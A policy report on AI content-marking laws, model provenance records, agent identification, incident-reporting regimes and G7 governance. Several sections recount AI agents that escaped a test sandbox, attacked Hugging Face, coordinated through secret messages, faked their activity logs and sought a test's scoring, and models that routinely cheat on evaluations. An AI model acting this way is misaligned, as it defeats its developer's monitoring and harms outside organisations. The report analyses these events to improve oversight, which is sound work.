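Three large jurisdictions now require marks on AI-made content, although they put the duties on different companies.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who marks content | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Providers of services to the public | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; text is exempt |
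| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the voluntary code | Metadata that identifies the provider | A record of the provider, system and time |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on public affairs | Content that could mislead the public | Offered to the user as an option |
| Online platforms | The code encourages them to preserve metadata | They must check for marks and label content | From 2027, large ones must show provenance data |

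In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use these systems must label deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, gives providers of systems that were on the market before that date until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. This is the only extension under Article 50, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* (2026).

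The code fills in the technical details. Providers that sign it must add both signed metadata and a watermark to pictures, audio and video, so that each makes up for the other's weakness. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short passages are exempt. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the metadata requirement, although the code never names it. Providers must also offer a free detector, and a provider that goes out of business must hand its detector to the authorities so that they can still recognise old content.

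At present a fact-checker may have to try each company's detector in turn. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either with a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector or with a public label in the content that points to it. This is probably the code's most useful requirement, because a mark doesn't help people who don't know which detector to use.

The code had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Meta signed this one, though it had stayed out of the EU's code for general-purpose models. DeepSeek, xAI and the image company Midjourney are not on the list. Article 50 applies to providers whether or not they sign, but the European Commission explains that those that don't must convince national authorities one by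 one that their own methods are adequate.

China's labelling measures involve platforms much more directly. A platform must check uploaded files for hidden metadata and tell users when the metadata confirms that content is AI-made. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the content to be AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected. These grades reflect uncertainty better than a simple yes or no. Users can ask a provider for content without a visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The authorities can use that record to trace dissidents as well as fraudsters.

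A 2025 amendment delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. Providers must supply a free detection tool and face penalties of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The amendment also extends the law to large platforms and camera makers. From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data, and cameras first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must offer to record it. These duties address a serious gap in the European rules, under which a social network can delete the metadata from a picture that the provider marked correctly. California's law still does little about someone who runs an open-weight model at home with the watermark switched off.

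### What went into a model

When training ended, Calder signed a hash of its language model's weights, much as its image generator signs a picture. The weights fill about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but a standard hash of them is only 32 bytes. A hospital that downloads the weights can hash its copy and compare the result with the signed hash to find out whether a supplier or an intruder has changed even one number.

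This check identifies only exact copies. If another company trains the model further or compresses it to run on cheaper chips, the weights change and the hash no longer matches. Investigators can compare two models for signs of common ancestry, but this gives them only a probability. A hospital that uses the model over the internet never holds the weights, so it has to trust Calder or an auditor about which version it is using. A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, since Calder can sign one that gives dangerous medical advice.

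Outsiders depend on a developer's own documentation to learn what went into a model. The EU's AI Act already requires a public summary of training data, and the Commission's July 2025 template includes the names of large public datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text. Most providers need to list only the top 10 percent of domains, so a novelist with a small website may never find out whether a model was trained on it.

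A software bill of materials gives customers more detail. It works like the ingredients list on packaged food and lets an organisation find out quickly whether its systems contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published minimum elements for such a list for AI. There are 50 elements in seven groups:

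- The record itself, including its author, date and signature
- The whole AI system and how data moves through it
- Each model, with its hash, training methods and the earlier models it came from
- The datasets, with their sources, collection methods and licences
- The software and hardware that run the system
- Security measures and known vulnerabilities
- Performance and security measurements

Suppose researchers find that someone has planted false dosages in a medical dataset. A hospital group could search its bills of materials for the dataset's name and hash. It might find that its scheduling model never used the data, but that its triage model was built on another company's model that did. Without these records, the group would have to ask every supplier and wait for replies.

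The G7 list adds to the general rules for software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated in July in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Both rely on whoever writes the bill of materials being honest and well informed. The G7 text lets someone other than the developer write it, and that author may enter "unknown" if they can't access a file, for example for the hash of a model that the supplier keeps secret. The author's signature shows who made the claims and that nobody has altered them since, but not that Calder listed every dataset. An auditor would have to check that by comparing the bill with the training logs.

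The elements are also voluntary, and the working group concedes that a bill of materials does little for security unless organisations connect it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities. The group considered adding an entry for a system's degree of autonomy, which would help to judge the damage if someone took control of the system. It left the entry out because countries may handle autonomy differently.

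### A world registry of model origins

A shared registry could help an investigator who finds an unfamiliar model and doesn't know which of thousands of companies holds its bill of materials. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), written with the engineering association IEEE, proposes a Global AI Observatory with four registries, covering harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and updating history of AI systems, and the provenance of data, code and models. The history registry is meant especially for countries that can't afford to evaluate systems themselves. Those countries could use the provenance registry to check whether a test result applies to the model they have bought.

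The proposal describes the provenance registry in a single sentence and calls the whole plan a "skeleton framework". Nearly three months later, Kaspersen and Wallach (2023) submitted it to the United Nations technology envoy in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, together with a fuller case for the observatory by other researchers. That fuller case lists six activities, including an incident database and a register of the most influential AI systems, but not a provenance registry. Neither document explains who would have to file a record, what it would contain or who would check it.

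A workable registry would probably store records about models rather than the models themselves, since a worldwide collection of weights and training data would attract thieves. Each entry could hold a model's hash, its developer's signature and the hashes of the models it descends from. An investigator with a copy of the weights could look up the hash and trace the model's ancestry. If Calder withdrew a model because of a hidden flaw, the registry could also list its known descendants, whose users may not know they are affected.

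Web certificates are an encouraging precedent for a model registry. Certificate authorities enter new website certificates in public logs that outsiders can inspect but nobody can secretly rewrite, so a website's owner can spot a false one. However, this happened because the main browsers rejected certificates that weren't in the logs, and a model registry would need similar pressure, perhaps from cloud companies or government buyers. It would also miss the models that matter most to an investigator, because a criminal who modifies an open model has no reason to register the result. Some honest developers would hesitate to register too, since competitors could learn a lot about a developer's methods from its list of parent models and datasets.

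### Whose agent did this?

At least four parties were involved when Calder's agent switched off the hospital's alarm. Calder trained the model, a software firm may have built the agent around it, the hospital group ran it, and a member of staff gave the instructions. Identifying the model doesn't establish which of them should be held responsible for the accident.

An agent identifier would work much like a car's licence plate. The hospital group would register its agent and receive a signed credential that names the operator and the model version. The agent would attach the credential to each request, and the alarm system would check it and keep a log. Most people who deal with the agent would need to see only the identifier, while an investigator could ask the registrar who operates the agent. If the agent started other agents, each one's credential would name the agent that started it,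 so that investigators could trace the instruction back to a person. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual running copies of a system, partly so that people know whom to contact when one needs to be shut down. Parts of this already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites so that they can recognise it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed how slow attribution can be without such a system. According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. A victim can see which addresses and accounts an intruder used but can't tell from them which company's model chose the targets, and in this case the records that could show that belonged to OpenAI.

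An identifier might not have helped much, because these agents had broken out of a test and had no reason to present one. Identifiers are suited to the ordinary case, where the operator is willing to be found but it is hard to tell which of several companies is responsible. Websites could give unidentified software less access, but they can't always distinguish it from a person who prefers to stay anonymous, and requiring everyone to prove their identity would mean a serious loss of anonymity.

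Investigators need records that don't depend on an agent's cooperation when the agent has escaped or belongs to a criminal. Developers could keep detailed logs of what their agents do on outside networks and store them where the agents can't alter them. They would have to keep the logs long enough for investigators to trace how an attack began. Each developer could run a contact point that answers within hours when a victim asks whether one of the developer's agents carried out an attack. Some proposals would also require incident reports to identify the agent involved.

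## Which AI incidents should be reported, and what should follow?

Knowing whose agent caused harm is useful only if somebody reports the harm. In 2026, frontier AI agents broke into several outside companies. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, the public learned about these break-ins from victims, developers, researchers and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but none of the break-ins became public through mandatory reports.

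### Harm, near miss or hazard

The earlier example, in which Calder's agent switched off a hospital alarm and patients were injured, is a harm event. If a nurse had noticed and switched the alarm back on before anyone was hurt, it would have been a near miss. If an engineer had found that the agent had permission to switch off alarms, that would have been a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts an event as an incident only if it causes harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard.

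If a law requires reports only of severe harm, officials will mostly learn of incidents that were already in the news. Reports of near misses can warn them earlier, but near misses are harder to define. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises two further disputes that 36 experts discussed at a closed meeting in London in December 2025. One is whether deliberate misuse counts when the system works as designed, as when a fraudster uses a deepfake. The other is whether gradual effects such as job losses count. There is a good case for requiring frontier developers to report misuse that got past a safeguard, because they can repair the safeguard. Job losses are poorly suited to incident reporting because they have no single date or chain of events to reconstruct, and labour statistics track them better.

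### Who tells whom, and how fast

Calder knows how its model works, but it may never hear about injuries the hospital sees, because contracts often stop such companies from sharing what they know. A reporting duty on Calder alone would miss those accidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) therefore favours combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. The American state laws also let members of the public report incidents, but the agencies have to review only the developers' reports and may ignore those from the public.

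Reports could go to a regulator, which can act on them but which companies have reason to fear, or to an agency without power to punish, which may be told more but has to persuade others to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) that policymakers often confuse reporting an incident with sharing information and with responding to an emergency. If an AI agent is attacking a company, someone needs to phone the company immediately. A report to a state office may help prevent later attacks, but it won't stop that one.

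Short deadlines can also make reports less accurate. Calder might know within hours that its agent had switched off the alarm, but not why. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, advise against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that the developer send a bare notice first and the details later if a full report would get in the way of stopping the harm.

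Public reports let outsiders find mistakes, but a company that expects bad publicity or a lawsuit will write as little as it can. Confidentiality reduces the worry about publicity. A safe harbour, a promise not to use a report against whoever filed it, reduces the worry about lawsuits. But if the promise is too broad, a company could avoid paying its victims by reporting the incident first.

Someone also has to investigate the incident. The developer has the logs and the expertise, but it has a stake in the findings. A regulator may also have a conflict of interest if it accepted the practice that failed. An independent investigator avoids both conflicts but needs legal power to obtain records, or the developer will decide what the investigator sees.

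### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk (over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage) comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
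- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the last event can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Under these definitions, if thieves copied all of Calder's weights, Calder would not have to report the theft until someone was injured.

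The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This covers some accidents that the state laws don't. If Calder's chatbot gave a patient fatal medical advice, the EU would require a report, but the states probably would not, because nobody would have lost control of the model and the model would not have deceived Calder.

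The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
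| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Deadline runs from | "Discovering" the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning that the model was involved |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
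| Follow-up | Optional | Optional, unless the office adds a rule | Optional | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

The start of a deadline can matter more than its length. Mondaq points out that California's act does not define "discover". Calder could argue that it discovered an incident only when its lawyers decided that the event met the definition, perhaps weeks after engineers saw it. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument.

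A state report can also be very short. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement". Corrections and additions are optional. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws and plan yearly anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are perhaps five to eight large developers, so a summary detailed enough to be useful might also identify the company.

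New York's new office can make rules, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These could also require follow-up reports after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

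### The OECD's common form

Officials can't easily combine reports that use different forms. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes a shared form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The fields fall into eight groups. After the hospital accident, a report might look like this:

| Group | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, date and description of the alarm failure, with supporting documents |
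| Harm details | Physical injury to several patients, and how severe it was |
| People and planet | Patients and hospital staff affected |
| Economic context | Health care; the agent managed equipment schedules |
| Data and input | Equipment records and instructions from staff |
| AI model | Calder's language model and what is known about it |
| Task and output | Scheduling, with authority to act without approval |
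| Other information | Anything else that would help to explain the accident |

A common form would let a hospital regulator in one country search for similar failures in another. It would also help researchers see whether accidents cluster around one use of AI, such as agents that can act without approval. But the OECD can't make anyone fill in the form, and the framework sets no reporting deadline and provides no investigator.

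The OECD also runs a database of AI incidents. The number of incidents it lists rose by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. The database draws on news stories, so the rise could reflect more accidents, more coverage or both. Reports from developers would make the trend easier to interpret.

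### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

| Date | What happened | What people outside OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face sees an intruder but doesn't know whose it is |
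| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public learns of the attack but not its source |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | Still not the source |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The source, with few details |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at a security conference | The sequence of events, as OpenAI tells it |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page analysis | Much of what the agents did, but less about OpenAI's own decisions |

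Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

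The known damage was limited. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that it had tampered with public models, according to The Record. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events, and when its staff tried to analyse them with frontier AI models, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. An emergency contact at the AI companies might have solved that problem, though a reporting law would not have.

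The first explanations also changed. In July, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model together. By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed it mainly to an internal research model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed more interested in how the test's scoring worked. The EU code's system of an early notice followed by updates suits such events better than a single report filed within 72 hours, which would have recorded only the earlier account.

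The breach was one of several. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. Mission Local recounts that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. KQED reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. The other developers may have contained their models better, been worse at detecting failures, or chosen not to disclose them.

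### Did any law require a report?

Of the state laws, only California's was in force in July, but the test would be the same in New York and Illinois. The first three parts of the definition don't apply, because nobody died or was physically injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining part, deception, has several elements, all of which must be present.

For the incident to qualify, the agents must have deceived their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena considered the question in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that they left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger, though a court could still ask whether the agents faked the logs in order to defeat OpenAI's monitoring.

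The act also excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills on a set task, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI and attack another company.

The hardest requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that an event with limited financial damage and no injuries meets it. But the act's list of catastrophic dangers includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether it showed a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the developer has to decide before an official sees any evidence.

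A California official told legislators in August that the breach fell below the threshold, but his remarks, as quoted by Mission Local, don't explain which element was missing. His office later added only that not every cybersecurity incident at an AI company is reportable under the law. METR's evidence about the logs came out after the hearing, so the office has good reason to look again.

If the act applied and OpenAI "discovered" the incident on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. Under the 72-hour rule in the other two states, it would have been due by 23 July. Either report could have contained less than OpenAI had already told the public on 21 July. A broader definition would therefore help only if officials could also ask for more detail.

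OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks that involve a signatory's model, so a report would have been due by 25 July on the same assumption about discovery. The legal duty to report is less certain, because the act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. The duty would apply if the breach seriously harmed property or violated EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Hugging Face was still checking in July whether the intruder had reached customer data. The Commission's power to fine such providers began only in August.

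The event would be at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because an agent that can break into one company could plausibly harm another, but that classification would not have required anyone to report it.

### What the reviews could and could not establish

METR and Redwood reconstructed much of the agents' behaviour, including how about 1,200 agents came to use an unauthorised message board and how around 700 joined the attack. This evidence is valuable because developers had little public information about large groups of agents working together against instructions. In its own report, OpenAI disclosed that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

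OpenAI chose the period the outside reviewers could study. Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July. Both leave out May, and the reviewers had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about why the company failed to stop them sooner.

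OpenAI's report covers some of this, but outsiders have only the company's account of who knew about the warning signs and what they decided. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. The California attorney general's investigation may uncover more, since a state prosecutor can legally demand evidence. But its purpose is to decide whether someone broke the law, which gives the company good reason to say as little as possible.

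### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI would first extend mandatory reporting to near misses. If such a rule had applied in May or June, OpenAI would have had to report the escapes it noticed before its agents reached Hugging Face. The main objection is that officials would drown in reports. METR found earlier in the year that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Suppose Calder runs 50,000 agent tests a month, and the agent tries something forbidden in 1 percent of them:

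all forbidden attempts = 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 reports a month

attempts that get past a containment control, if 1 in 100 succeeds = 5 reports a month

The second rule is manageable and would still have covered the July agents once they left their test environment. The London meeting's summary favors voluntary reporting of near misses, but that leaves the decision to the company with the most to lose from reporting.

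GovAI also wants the rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover some internal incidents, and their forms include questions about internal use. But a model counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through training may not qualify yet. In August OpenAI asked California to cover models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposed duty concerns conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. It would cover the Hugging Face breach but not an agent that deceived its supervisors without leaving OpenAI's network.

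Developers might respond to such a rule by testing less, so that they have fewer findings to report. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum testing requirements and let companies combine some findings in periodic reports.

GovAI's third recommendation is to have serious incidents and near misses investigated independently. These investigations would be expensive, investigators would see trade secrets and security weaknesses, and qualified people are scarce. Those problems justify investigating only a handful of cases a year, but they are a weak argument for letting the developer set the terms. METR and Redwood had the skills to examine OpenAI's safeguards and needed only permission to do it.

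The fourth recommendation is to attribute agents more reliably. As the last section explained, identifiers threaten anonymity, and an escaped agent won't show one. So a duty on developers to answer victims' questions quickly would probably have helped Hugging Face more than identifiers.

The fifth recommendation, to specify which data developers must keep, is probably the cheapest. An investigator would want the agents' instructions, their activity logs and a copy of the exact model. For Calder, the copy would take up about 800 gigabytes, which costs little to store. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost when the logs contain customers' conversations, though an internal test may not involve customers.

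GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early and frank reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back gradually if they take part in good faith. However, a safe harbour could also protect a developer from liability for the accident itself. A narrower version would stop a regulator from fining Calder on the basis of its own report, but would still let the injured patients sue and prove their case with other evidence.

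The last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix each failure, someone check the repairs, and other developers learn the lessons. Companies will object that attackers could learn of a shared weakness before everyone has fixed it. Frontier Model Forum members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. A regulator could let companies share the technical details privately first and publish the general lesson after the repairs. The regulator would still need experts who can tell whether a repair works, and a small state office may not have them.

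### What aviation does differently

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misread the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Two years after that, the US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that airlines could learn from each other's near misses.

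The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. NASA removes names from the reports and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for breaking a rule, as long as the violation was not deliberate or criminal and did not involve an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

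The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the regulator, investigates accidents to find their cause. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or write rules, and claimants can't use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any it rejects.

In OpenAI's case, the two channels would have handled different incidents. Reports of the early escapes could have gone to a confidential office that warned other developers. The attack on Hugging Face would have gone to investigators with the power to examine OpenAI's decisions as well as its agents. A safe harbour modelled on aviation's would not have protected OpenAI from penalties for the attack, because aviation's exemption doesn't cover accidents.

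Much of this can apply to AI. A government can separate the office that collects near misses from the one that imposes fines, give investigators access to records, and require public responses to their recommendations. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also draws on aviation, nuclear power and biological research. Its regime would begin only after a model is deployed, so it would not have covered the model that mainly drove the July attack, which was still internal.

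Aviation's confidential reporting will be harder to copy. Removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a huge unreleased model could come from only a few companies. Employees could also report, but their managers might recognise them from the details. An AI office would have to rely less on anonymity and more on legal protection for people who report.

Aviation also has standard measures of danger. Air traffic controllers know how far apart aircraft should be, so they can tell when two came too close. AI developers have no common measure of how close an agent came to causing a disaster. For now, a rule could require reports of events that are easier to recognise, such as an agent leaving its test environment or altering its own logs.

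Publishing the lessons is also safer in aviation, because a warning about a confusing airport chart doesn't help an attacker much, while one about a flaw in an AI agent's containment might. And airliners carry standard flight recorders that investigators can read, whereas each AI developer decides what to log.

Finally, a treaty sets out who investigates an air crash. The country where the aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built may send representatives. AI has no equivalent, so if Calder's agent ran on computers in Virginia and injured patients in a Canadian hospital, no treaty would settle who led the investigation or whether the Canadians could see Calder's logs.

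## Could a G7 committee host these tools?

In 2026 Canada and France both sought the G7's help with AI risks that cross borders. The G7 consists of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Their leaders meet every year, and the European Union also takes part. Most frontier developers outside China are headquartered in one of these seven countries.

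The G7 is a series of meetings rather than an organisation, with no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates among members each calendar year, and the member holding it sets the agenda and supplies the officials who run the meetings. The leaders' agreements aren't legally binding, and a joint text needs every member's consent.

The G7 presidency changes hands every year, which makes it hard to sustain work on any subject. Japan used its presidency in 2023 to launch a code of conduct for AI developers, and Italy followed in 2024 with a plan for companies to report on it. Canada's summit in June 2025 mostly dropped the topic. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a leaders' statement about growth and competitiveness, with schemes to speed up the use of AI in government and small firms. A year later,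 under France, the dangers of frontier models were back on the agenda.

A standing committee would keep the same officials working on AI from one presidency to the next. It could hold records, keep a list of emergency contacts, and follow up on what companies and governments had promised. The G7 already has a few expert groups that outlast presidencies. One is the Cyber Expert Group, made up of finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. In a statement that HM Treasury (2025) published, the group encouraged governments to watch for new cyber risks from AI. Such groups can write guidance, but their members have other jobs and answer to their own governments. Running any of the five tools would take permanent staff and an agreed budget.

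### The code and questionnaire the G7 already has

The G7 adopted the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct in October 2023. It asks organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems to take 11 actions, some of which correspond to four of the five tools.

| Tool | What the code asks developers to do | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses, and disclose risk policies | Who checks the information |
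| Audit | Use independent outside testing as well as their own | Who chooses the testers and what they may see |
| Provenance | Mark AI-made content, for example with watermarks, where technically feasible | How people can detect every company's marks |
| Incident reporting | Share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers | The deadline, the recipient and the threshold |
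| Licence | Nothing | |

Other actions cover cybersecurity, safety research, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

At first nobody monitored whether companies followed the code. G7 countries asked the OECD, which also runs the incident database described in the last section, to find a way to do this. The OECD piloted a reporting framework in mid-2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, 2025). A developer fills in a standard questionnaire about how it assesses and manages risks, reports incidents and shares information. The answers go on a public website, and the OECD expects companies to report every year.

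The OECD named 13 companies that had pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 were Japanese, including Fujitsu and Rakuten, and the list did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Nineteen organisations submitted answers in April 2025. By 2 October 2026, 31 organisations' answers to a revised questionnaire were online, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Seven of the organisations that answered were Japanese both times, so the growth came from other countries.

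Some press reports in May gave a larger number. Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) said 56 French organisations had joined. But Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing Le Monde, reported 56 new companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, although those three had already pledged in February 2025. Some of the 56 may have promised to report but not yet done so, which would explain why only 31 sets of answers were online in October.

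Nobody is responsible for checking the companies' answers. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, point out that a company can submit false facts or describe poor practices and still appear under the Hiroshima brand. The framework's website says the brand isn't an endorsement, but customers may take it for one. Calder, for example, could write that it tests every model for dangerous autonomous behaviour, even though it skipped one of those tests. The OECD can't see the test logs and would publish the statement as Calder wrote it.

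The framework still has some value. Researchers can compare companies' answers to the same questions. In 2025, da Mota and colleagues thought that no other transparency initiative had as much support from governments and American developers.

### From a review council to a "technology stability board"

Proposals for a G7 body to review AI developers go back at least to June 2025, when da Mota and colleagues suggested a council of governments, companies and other groups. The council would read the existing Hiroshima reports, publish the best practices it found, recommend improvements to each company, and help G7 and OECD governments adopt compatible rules. It would have no power to punish anyone, but governments could require developers to report, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. The G7 summit in Canada, held just after the proposal appeared, produced nothing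 similar.

On 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers issued a declaration in Paris commending the revised reporting framework. They promised talks on making different methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare. They also acknowledged that criminals and other malicious actors could misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. But they did not create a committee or ask anyone to verify what companies report.

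The ministers had trouble agreeing even on less sensitive subjects. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) describes AI's energy use as the main dispute with the United States. The French minister considered it progress that Washington accepted the need to discuss the matter.

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models, which they could use to build stronger cyber defences. The National's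 *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Europe had something to offer in return, including a leading market for industrial AI.

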